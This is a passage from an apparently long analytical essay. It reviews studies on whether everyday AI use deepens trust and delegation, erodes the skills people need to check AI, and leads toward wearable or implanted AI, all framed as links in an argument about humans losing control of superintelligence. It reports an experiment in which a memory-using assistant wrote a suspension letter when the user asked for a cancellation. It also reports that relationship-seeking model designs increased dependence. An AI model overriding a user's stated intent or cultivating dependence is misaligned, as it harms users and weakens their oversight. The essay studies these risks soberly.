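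This is evidence against the idea that people always delegate more as they gain experience, but it has the same weakness as the evidence in favor. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may have been different from the start, and that people who signed up a year ago and then quit do not appear in the data. Some long-standing users may also have moved the tasks they delegate outright to Claude Code, which would make their remaining chats look more collaborative.

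METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, found growing reliance on AI by accident (METR 2026). In early 2025, AI tools had made experienced open-source developers in its study 19 per cent slower, and that August it began a second experiment to see whether this had changed. The 57 developers listed their planned tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. But more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had left some tasks off their lists for the same reason. One developer compared doing too much by hand to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

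METR thinks the main cause was that developers now expected AI to save them more time, but it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave them less reason to work without AI. The developers may well have been right to expect this. Those who had also been in the first study were an estimated 18 per cent faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR believes the true benefit is larger, because the tasks that developers held back were probably those on which AI helps most. This is good evidence that AI was becoming more convenient. It also suggests the beginning of dependence, since the developers were now reluctant to give AI up, even if they still could. METR did not measure whether they trusted the AI's code more or checked it less.

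### Following the same people

Some researchers have asked the same people about AI more than once. The clearest example of growing trust among experts is a field study of logistics professionals by Kahr and colleagues, described in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). The professionals came to trust an AI system over time, even though they recognised its flaws. Their trust seemed to depend partly on whether the system was transparent and behaved consistently.

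Students who used GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, had more mixed reactions. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that after first using it, 49.3 per cent trusted it more and 16.9 per cent trusted it less. After a longer project with it, 39.4 per cent trusted it more than they had after first use, but 36.6 per cent trusted it less. Many students apparently learned about its faults by working with it. Programmers can notice such faults more easily because incorrect code often fails visibly.

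*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that people rated AI as more reliable over three rounds of a survey, while their trust came to depend more on the context. But the rounds had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, so at least 15 people in the second round were not in the first, and the change could be due to different people answering.

People may also use AI more without trusting it. The participants in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) rejected the idea that a chatbot could be trustworthy or untrustworthy. They cared about how using it made them feel, and feeling able to do more could keep them using it even after consequential mistakes. That motive is closer to convenience than to trust, so a person who says they don't trust AI may still be coming to depend on it.

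Two larger trials looked at emotional reliance. In one, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. Neither emotional dependence on the chatbot nor problematic use increased significantly from week to week. People who used the chatbot for longer each day scored slightly higher on both, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But longer use could be a result of dependence rather than a cause of it, so this trial gives link 2 little support.

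In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found some deepening of reliance. They had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it warm and eager for a relationship with some participants and cold and formal with others. They also assigned participants to discuss either emotional matters or British politics. Each week they measured reliance, meaning whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acted on its advice or used its information. On a 100-point scale, reliance was 7.2 points higher in the emotional group than in the political group in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. Over the four weeks, the emotional group's ratings of the AI's helpfulness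 fell relative to the political group's.

So the gap in reliance grew even as the people who relied more on the AI found it less and less useful, which is hard to explain as a sensible response to good performance. But the gap could have grown because reliance rose in one group or because it fell in the other. Kirk and colleagues also found that participants felt sadder each week when their conversations ended, although most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access to the model.

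Kirk and colleagues classified 23 per cent of participants as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more over time while liking it less. But the study sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, so about a quarter would have landed in each group if both trends had been random. The comparison between the randomly assigned versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person fell into the dependency group. So an assistant's design can affect how attached people become to it, but the effect was small after a month.

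### Does trust carry over to stronger systems?

Even if people come to trust a weak assistant more, link 4 requires that trust to carry over to a stronger one. There are ordinary reasons to expect this. People who habitually read only the totals have no particular reason to stop when a new version arrives. A programmer who has set her agent to run without approval may never revisit the setting. Companies often put a new model behind the same brand name and chat window, so users may hardly notice the change.

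An assistant that remembers its users gives them another reason to stay with it, but its memory can work against them when they change their minds. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 participants. In one condition, the assistant was supposed to write a letter cancelling an arrangement but wrote one suspending it instead. In that condition, 75 per cent of participants sent the assistant's letter, including 11 who said at the end that they still wanted to cancel. Yang did not test a stronger model taking over the memory, but such a model could presumably make the same kind of substitution more skilfully.

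Anthropic's figures on Claude Code provide a little evidence that people keep their habits when the model changes. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of work that Claude did without human intervention grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. According to The Decoder, they grew steadily across model releases, without the sharp jumps expected if better models were the only cause. If users had judged each new model afresh, the growth might have paused or reversed after each release. But these stretches show what a few unusual users did, and the differences between the models were small compared with the step to a superintelligence.

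Kirk and colleagues found that experience with one AI can change how people think about AI in general. After a month of conversations, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking model believed more strongly that AI systems are conscious than people who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one, by about five points out of 100. They were also more interested in future AI companionship. A single conversation had no significant effect on either measure a month later. Repeated exposure apparently led people to generalise from one system to others, but neither measure shows whether they would accept another system's judgment.

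The main argument against transfer is that weak assistants make visible mistakes, which should teach people to be careful. Psychologists have found that people can even become too careful. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes algorithm aversion, in which a few visible errors reduce trust by more than the evidence warrants, and people then rely less even on algorithms that outperform them. Suppose the budget assistant has been right 95 times out of 100 and then makes another error. Its accuracy falls from 95 per cent to about 94. An analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time would be showing algorithm aversion if she stopped using it because of that error. If this reaction is common, years of using faulty assistants might leave people too suspicious of a superintelligence rather than too trusting.

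Other experiments have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with algorithm aversion, because people may favour an algorithm until they see it fail. In that case, aversion might not protect anyone for long. Users have not yet seen a new model make mistakes, and they may assume that the company has fixed the old ones. People who think weak assistants will teach us caution therefore have to assume that distrust carries over from one system to the next, which is no better established than that trust does.

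Aversion also depends on seeing the errors, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that people often miss them without feedback. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites Lu and Yin's finding that when people get little feedback on an AI's performance, they use rules of thumb that can make them rely on it too much or too little. Programmers whose code crashes may learn to be careful, but people who ask for advice about their marriage will rarely find out what would have happened if they had ignored it. As AI improves, its remaining errors will probably be harder for users to spot, so they may learn less from experience.

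None of these studies directly tests whether deferring to a weak assistant makes people defer more to a stronger one. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) comes close in its design. Its researchers gave OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails and run commands by itself, to 20 students who knew chatbots well but had little experience delegating to agents. But all 20 had used ChatGPT, so the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't.

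A proper test would randomly assign some people to use a weak assistant for several months and others to go without one, then give everyone the same stronger system with a few planted errors. If trust carries over, the first group should accept more of the errors. The first few sessions would be the most informative, because both groups could soon come to trust a system that is nearly always right. METR's experience suggests that such a trial would be hard to run, since the people most attached to AI would refuse to join if they might have to spend months without it.

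Deference could also carry over to a new model even if trust does not. According to a standard account of delegation, people become more likely to rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. A new model might have to earn trust from the beginning, but its users would keep the level of self-confidence they already had. If years of using a weak assistant had lowered that confidence, they would need less trust in the new model before deferring to it. Shaw and Nave found that a chatbot made people more confident, but in answers they could get help with, so the result is little evidence of how confident they would be working alone.

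## Do people lose the skills they need to check AI or do without it?

Link 3 of the argument is that people become less able to check AI assistants or to work without them. Losing a skill because a machine now does the work is usually called deskilling, and it can happen in several ways. In the budget office, a new analyst who has only ever edited the assistant's drafts never learned to build a forecast. A colleague who built forecasts for ten years is out of practice. A third analyst could still build one, but gives up after ten minutes because the assistant would have finished by now. The best evidence on the first and third losses comes from randomised experiments that lasted about an hour or less. The best evidence on the second, where skills fade, comes from non-randomised studies of doctors' routine work over months.

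### Which skills matter for control

Losing a skill to a machine matters for control when people need that skill to notice that the machine is wrong or to take over when it fails. People have given up many skills to machines without losing control of anything important. Before satellite positioning, for example, a ship's officer far from land worked out her position from the sun and stars. An officer who never learned to do this can still tell that GPS has gone wrong if it shows the ship on land, or if two receivers give different positions. Near a coast, she can take over with a chart, a compass and radar. She would badly miss the old skill only in mid-ocean with every satellite signal jammed.

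A reviewer who can no longer judge the work is in a worse position than the officer. Suppose the last experienced analyst in the budget office has forgotten why a change in how the city records overtime would spoil a forecast. She couldn't produce a better forecast, and the bad one looks fine to her because she has lost the skill she needed to notice the error.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, make a similar distinction for programmers. They expect that remembering a command's exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code, but that people who oversee AI will still need to read code, understand the concepts behind it and find out why it fails.

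Someone who keeps all her skills can still be a poor reviewer if she doesn't know the work well enough. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short piece of Java code by hand and produce another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in both. Participants found 11 per cent more errors in the code they had written themselves, and worked 20 per cent faster. They hadn't known they would have to look for errors, so they had no special reason to study the chatbot's code. Participants who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. These were tiny programs, and the gap might be larger or smaller in a system that takes months to build.

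### Skills never learned

Shen and Tamkin ran a randomised trial for Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write correct code for both tasks on request. Everyone knew there would be a quiz afterwards, and took it without AI.

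The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 17 per cent, but the difference it reports is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The widest gap was on debugging questions. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to debug, one of the skills a reviewer most needs.

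Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half had been coding for at least seven years, and those without AI did better on average at every level of experience. This kind of loss therefore also affects experienced people, who are still beginners with a tool that is new to them.

Quiz scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39 per cent, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Two who generated the code first and then asked about it averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because the participants chose their own approach, the better programmers may have asked better questions.

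The researchers quizzed the programmers right after the tasks and did not test them again. Those who scored badly could have learned the material soon afterward. The trial is good evidence that people learn less from a task when AI does much of it, but it can't show that they would still lack the skill a year later.

Two analyses cover longer periods, but neither was randomised. *PAUSE* (2026) cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they did worse on later supervised tests of what they had retained. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but there was no such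 pattern among users who had also qualified for elite contests. The elite programmers may have used AI to practise more while others used it to avoid practising, or the contests may have admitted only people whom AI had not harmed.

### Skills that fade

There is less evidence that AI erodes skills people already have. Sánchez searched for it in medicine and found one direct study, by Budzyń and colleagues. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help spot polyps during colonoscopies. The study compared the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those they did without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145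 of 648), a relative fall of about 21 per cent.

The study was not randomised, and the mix of patients may have changed. If the doctors tended to use the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, they would have found fewer adenomas in the remaining colonoscopies even if their skill hadn't changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill one still uses regularly. The doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully after getting used to the AI pointing out possible adenomas.

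A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the inexperienced doctors' results before and after AI. AI helped these doctors while they were using it, but there is no clear sign that it taught them anything or made them worse.

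Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. They suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That is plausible, but nobody has observed this. The Norwegian trial did not measure unaided work during the AI period, so it can't show whether skill faded and then returned. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may hardly have relied on it. The trial also had too few doctors to rule out a drop of about five percentage points among the experienced ones. Still, a temporary lapse of attention fits both studies better than a permanent loss of skill.

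Skills might decline more when they go unused for longer. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who had relied more on GPS over their lives had poorer spatial memory when they navigated without it. A three-year follow-up found the same pattern. But people with a bad sense of direction have more reason to use GPS, which may explain some of the association.

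Memory researchers have known since the nineteenth century that even a badly faded skill is usually quicker to relearn than it was to learn. Margondai and colleagues accept this but worry about the delay, because a pilot or surgeon who needs a skill now can't spend a month recovering it. A delay of several months could be just as bad for an office with a budget due in June.

### The willingness to make an effort

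A person who has kept a skill may still not bother to use it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Participants solved fraction problems in the first two and answered reading-comprehension questions in the third. Some had a GPT-5-based assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and since there was no penalty for wrong answers, skipping one suggests that they didn't want to try.

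| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, after AI help (%) | Solved, no AI earlier (%) | Skipped, after AI help (%) | Skipped, no AI earlier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who couldn't solve at least three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers, so more weak participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI became available. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in problems skipped was no longer statistically significant.

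The AI group's lower scores on fractions could also reflect missed practice rather than damage to anyone's ability, since the other group had just worked through 11 or 12 problems alone. On reading, the AI group solved significantly fewer problems and skipped significantly more. Missed practice is a less convincing explanation there, because answering five questions probably teaches an adult very little about reading. Some participants may just have been annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through.

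In the second experiment, 61 per cent of people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had worked without AI throughout. Again, participants chose how to use the AI, though the groups had scored about the same on the earlier test.

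Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. Someone used to getting answers in seconds finds ten minutes of work more tiresome, so she hands over the next task too, and working alone then feels harder still. If this is right, dependence could reinforce itself even in people who have lost no skill. But the experiments didn't test this mechanism, and because the final problems came immediately after participants lost access to the AI, nobody knows whether the effect lasts a day, or whether it builds up with daily use.

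In an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35 per cent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot they explicitly warned participants not to, and about 25 per cent still did. Some may have felt unable to work without it, but paid online workers also have a reason to finish quickly.

### The essay study

The most widely reported study of AI and thinking is weaker evidence than any of these experiments. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain areas is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes later.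 In a fourth session, with only 18 participants, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and some measures of their connectivity were still low. Kosmyna and colleagues followed participants over four months and call the accumulated effect "cognitive debt".

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a study of this design would need about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings. They also counted a connection as significant when it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer such connections did not necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. In the fourth session, participants wrote on topics they had seen before, which could itself change how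 hard they had to think. The original paper also gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted more accurately in that session.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* tells us little about whether ChatGPT made anyone worse at writing. Its most believable result is that ChatGPT users had trouble quoting their essays, but that may not mean much. People can hardly be expected to remember sentences they didn't write, and Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting a sentence is a good measure of learning. Using a tool was not enough to cause the problem, since the search-engine group quoted their essays about as well as the group without tools. On the project's website, the researchers ask readers to treat all the conclusions as preliminary.

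### AI that builds skills

AI can also leave people better at working without it, or at least no worse. Some of the clearest evidence comes from trials that compared ways of using it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam they took alone. A tutor that used the same model with added prompts and guardrails did less harm.

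In a second trial, with 968 people, participants practised communicating with empathy themselves while the AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to above roughly five-sixths of it.

Beginners can also have AI write code for them without falling behind. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared people learning to program with and without a code generator. Those who had the generator wrote more correct code in less time. When they later worked without it, they did about as well as the others, and a week later they did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This may be partly because they had to modify code by hand after generating code, so they couldn't get through the course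 without understanding some of it.

In all these cases the person still did the part of the work that exercises the skill. People who want to learn can use an ordinary chatbot this way, and AI companies offer study modes. But someone with a deadline usually wants the answer, and most of the participants with AI in Liu and colleagues' second experiment asked for it even though nothing depended on their score. AI will probably make some people more skilled while many others lose skills or never learn them, as may already have happened on Codeforces. Whether enough skill remains for humans to keep control depends on who checks the AI. A city, for example, needs only a few people who can build a budget, as long as they work in the budget office and somebody listens to them.

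### Preference inversion

One might expect people who have lost an important skill to want it back. Margondai and colleagues predict that some of them won't. They call this preference inversion, and in their definition three things must all be true of the person:

- She prefers to go on delegating the task.
- She can no longer do it alone to the required standard.
- She discounts or denies the loss.

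Someone delegates rationally if she does so because the AI is better at the task, and she either could still do it herself or knows what she has given up. Suppose a budget office has an AI estimate the pension bill because the AI is better at it, and a councillor asks for the office's own estimate. An office that says "we can't do that any more, and it would take us two years to relearn" has delegated rationally by this definition. An office that can't produce the estimate either, but insists that it could if it needed to, shows preference inversion.

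Both offices depend equally on the assistant, so people can lose control without deceiving themselves. But the first office might hire a pension specialist or have its staff do some forecasts by hand, while the second sees no reason to because it doesn't think anything is missing.

Nobody has yet tested the theory of preference inversion. The developers who refused to join METR's study because they might have to work without AI meet the first condition, but METR did not test whether they had become worse at programming alone. The limited evidence on the third condition points the other way. Shen and Tamkin's participants with AI reported learning less than the others did, so they were at least partly aware of the effect on their learning. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, 36 per cent of participants said they understood their own code better than the code they had generated with AI. But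 these people were judging something they had done within the past hour or so, and the loss of a skill over ten years may be much harder to notice.

Margondai and colleagues do propose a test for another part of their theory. They predict that people who delegate more and more will keep most of their unaided ability up to some threshold and then lose it rapidly. If researchers tested people regularly without AI and found only a steady decline, that would count against the threshold. The researchers would have to look at each person separately, because the threshold may differ between people, and the average of many sudden drops at different points can look like a smooth decline.

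This would not test preference inversion itself, since someone could lose a skill suddenly and know it. To test for preference inversion, researchers would also need to ask people how well they expect to do without AI, then take it away and compare their scores with their predictions. They could then show the results to those who did far worse than they predicted and offer them a free refresher course. People who still said they had lost nothing and turned the course down would fit the theory rather well.

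## Does everyday use make people readier to build AI into themselves?

The habit of relying on AI can carry over to stronger systems (link 4) through integration as well as trust, as it did when the budget analysts began wearing earpieces. Integration matters to the argument only if people accept closer contact with AI than a chat window allows, and accept it partly because they have used the chat window. Several companies now sell or test closer forms of contact, but there is very little evidence that using AI makes people want them.

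### From the phone to the brain

The loosest degree of integration is an assistant that people consult when they choose to. Muse, an AI agent from Meta, books appointments and fills grocery carts for its users. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up within about six weeks, according to Mark Zuckerberg, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Meta's $299 Muse Charm Goes on Sale*. In December 2026 Meta began selling the Muse Charm, a $299 pocket device with two cameras and its own mobile connection. Its owner still chooses when to use it, pressing a button to talk to Muse, and the cameras take pictures only on request, according to Meta's *Meet Muse Charm, the First Device Made Just for Your Muse* (2026).

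An always-on wearable can comment on conversations its wearer never thought to ask about. The $99 pendant from the start-up Limitless, for example, listens to its wearer's everyday conversations, transcribes them and gives feedback. Observer's *Meta Acquires Limitless, an A.I. Pendant Company Backed by Sam Altman* (2025) reports that Meta was buying the company, and that Amazon had already bought the maker of Bee, a $50 bracelet that transcribes and summarises the wearer's day.

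A brain–computer interface links a computer to the brain, reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. Most of the implants now in trials carry commands out of the brain. In January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In the operation, which Vance describes in *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can move a cursor by thinking about where he wants it to go. The implant reads intended movements, so if he wants a chatbot's opinion he has to steer the cursor to the chat window and read the reply off the screen, as anyone else would. Vance's claim that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain" therefore overstates what the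 implant does.

Neuralink announced in November 2026 that it had more than 30 participants. Its rival Synchron avoids opening the skull by threading a mesh tube through the jugular vein to a blood vessel over the motor cortex. Ten volunteers in the United States and Australia received the first version and used it to send emails, browse the internet and shop, according to Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026). Synchron also implanted a second, wireless version in some people, then paused those trials because of a faulty cable. Together, the two companies have implanted devices in somewhat more than 40 people.

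Merge Labs, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, is at a much earlier stage. It raised $252 million in January 2026, with OpenAI as its largest investor, according to MPost's *OpenAI Leads Seed Investment In Merge Labs To Advance AI-Powered Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026). It wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* reports that Merge Labs is already running tests with an unspecified number of brain-injury patients, and that a commercial product could take years or even decades.

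Devices that send signals into the brain are older than any chatbot. Cochlear implants restore hearing, and electrodes ease the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Neuralink hopes to restore some sight with an implant called Blindsight, which was still awaiting regulatory approval in January 2026, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants*. An implant from the German company CorTec stimulates a stroke patient's brain to help movement recover and also lets the patient control a computer by thought. *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (Alexander, 2026) reports that CorTec's chief executive knew of no earlier implant that did both. But none of these devices gives the user an AI's opinion or a ready-made choice, and the argument about control applies in full only to integration that does.

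All Neuralink and Synchron implants so far are medical and experimental. American regulators have allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support a later application to sell a device, in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Silverman (2026) points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that this permission is not approval of the implant itself. According to Contrary Research, Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved consistently safe in patients. UNIAN reports that the company's target for starting on healthy people is 2030.

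For a healthy person, though, the present implant would not be worth having. According to Neuralink's own figures, collected in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), an able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10 bits per second, and several participants have reached that range. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. This is a large gain for someone like Arbaugh, who used to tap a screen with a stick held in his mouth. Someone with working hands can already use a mouse, and can talk three or four times faster than 40 words a minute.

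### Is there evidence that use leads to integration?

The philosopher Émile Torres makes the claim most directly in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), arguing that AI in schoolwork, friendship, jobs and music is "conditioning us to accept" a future in which digital beings replace biological ones. In Torres's account, each step looks trivial, and people protest for a while and then get used to it.

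Torres offers evidence that AI use is widespread, but not that it makes people readier to build AI into themselves. In a class of 350 students, two-thirds raised their hands when Torres asked whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment. They could all have been thinking of the same few classmates, and nobody asked them whether they would wear an AI pendant or accept an implant. Torres also counts students who hand their thinking to AI as already "merging" with it. If using AI counts as merging, then use leads to merging by definition, and we learn nothing about whether people who write essays with a chatbot will later want an implant.

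Whether everyday AI use makes people readier to build AI into themselves seems to be untested. A survey that found heavy AI users keener on brain implants would not show that AI use was the cause, because people who like new technology tend to try all of it. The Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) provides a baseline from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. In its survey of American adults, 56 per cent thought that widespread use of brain chips for faster and more accurate thinking would be bad for society, while 13 per cent thought it would be good. If opinion has become more favourable since then, chatbots might be the reason, but so might three years of news about paralysed people using brain implants to play chess.

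The closest experimental evidence comes from a trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which a month of talking to a relationship-seeking model left people more interested in future AI companionship than a month with a relationship-avoiding one. The AI changed what people wanted, but wanting another AI to talk to is very different from wanting surgery to have one implanted.

Research on technology acceptance gives a reason to expect some effect. In the standard model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, people intend to use a technology if they think it will be useful and easy to use. Someone who has talked to Muse for a year knows what it can do and how to ask for it, so she may well expect Muse in a pair of glasses to be useful and easy to use. She has learned much less about whether implant surgery is safe, or whether she would like a device she can't put down.

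### Why people might go further, and why they might not

Familiarity is one proposed mechanism, and companies clearly design for it. Owners of the Muse Charm choose its name, look and voice, and its outfits and animations change as they use it. It is the same Muse they already have on their phones, with the same memory of what matters to them. Meta has also added a test version of Muse to its smart glasses, according to The Straits Times' *AI at the press of a button*. A user can therefore move from phone to Charm to glasses without having to get used to a new assistant.

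People may accept in small steps a change they would refuse all at once. Someone who would refuse to let a company's AI hear everything she says might agree after two years of using a device that listens only when she presses a button, because she would compare the new device with the last one rather than with having no AI. Torres likens people in this position to frogs in slowly heating water.

People may also feel they have no choice. Zuckerberg has said that those without AI glasses will one day face a "significant cognitive disadvantage". He has a commercial interest in saying so because he sells the glasses, but his forecast could still come true. If half the lawyers in a town had an AI adviser in their ear during negotiations and won more often, the other half would have a reason to get one even if they disliked the idea. If this kind of pressure turns out to be the main force, people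 could integrate AI into themselves without everyday use having first made them comfortable with it.

Arbaugh chose his implant mainly for the chance to do more things for himself, rather than out of familiarity with AI. He had never heard of Neuralink when a friend rang him about the trial, and he hesitated at first, though he also loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. Altman must be among the people most used to AI. According to UNIAN, he dreams of thinking a question and having ChatGPT answer, but says he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head. These are only two men, but their choices suggest that need and the prospect of surgery can matter more than habit.

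Surgery is the one step toward building AI into oneself that can't be made small. Several weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads slipped out of his brain and he lost control of the cursor. Neuralink restored his control by changing the software that reads his signals, and says it has recorded no serious harm from its device. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, is more cautious about the field as a whole, concluding that no implant design should yet count as generally safe. The groups of patients are small and sometimes overlap between studies, and long-term follow-up is incomplete. A person with ALS may reasonably accept such risks, but a healthy person would be taking them for a much smaller benefit, such as saving a few seconds of typing.

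The barrier could fall if surgery became unnecessary. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that, besides Merge Labs, a start-up called Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound from outside the skull. A headset that people could take off at night would fit the pattern of small steps much better than an implant. It is not yet clear whether either company can get a useful signal this way.

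Privacy may put people off too. A pendant that records its wearer's conversations also records everyone she talks to, and they may object even if she doesn't. Implants raise a more serious privacy concern because they can record speech that a person only imagines. The company Paradromics is testing one in a 68-year-old Michigan woman who has largely lost the ability to speak clearly. It picks up brain activity both when she tries to speak and when she only imagines speaking, according to News India Times' *She lost her voice*. Researchers can tell the two apart, which should help them build a device that voices only what she means to say.

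The phone is perhaps the strongest barrier, because it already gives people most of what a wearable would, with no extra device to charge. Earlier AI gadgets failed to find lasting demand, as IBTimes UK notes, while phones offer increasingly capable assistants. Meta's technology chief calls the Charm an "exploration".

This is less reassuring for control than it looks. If the phone gives people most of the benefit, it can also give them most of the dependence. The developers who would not join METR's study because it might have meant working without AI had no AI implants or pendants. Link 4 can hold if people simply defer to AI, even if pendants fail to sell and no healthy person ever has an implant. Building AI into people would mainly make the dependence harder to notice and undo.

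### The case for merging

Some of the people building these devices think integration is how humans will keep control. In a 2017 blog post, Altman wrote that humanity could be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or could work out what a successful merge looks like. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) According to Inc. Russia, he thought the merge might come between 2025 and 2075 and called it the best-case scenario. The Conversation reports that Musk argues people who do not augment their intellects with such technology risk being wiped out by superintelligent AI.

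Their reasoning has some force. An unaided human would have far less than the requisite variety for controlling a superintelligence. They argue that if the AI were part of the human, its capacity would be hers, and there would be no separate machine with its own purposes for her to lose control to.

Philosophers were asking whether an AI could be part of a person long before chatbots. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, because the notebook does the same job for him as memory does for her. They say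 that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

They don't extend this to every book or tool that a person uses. Otto's notebook qualifies because of the way he uses it:

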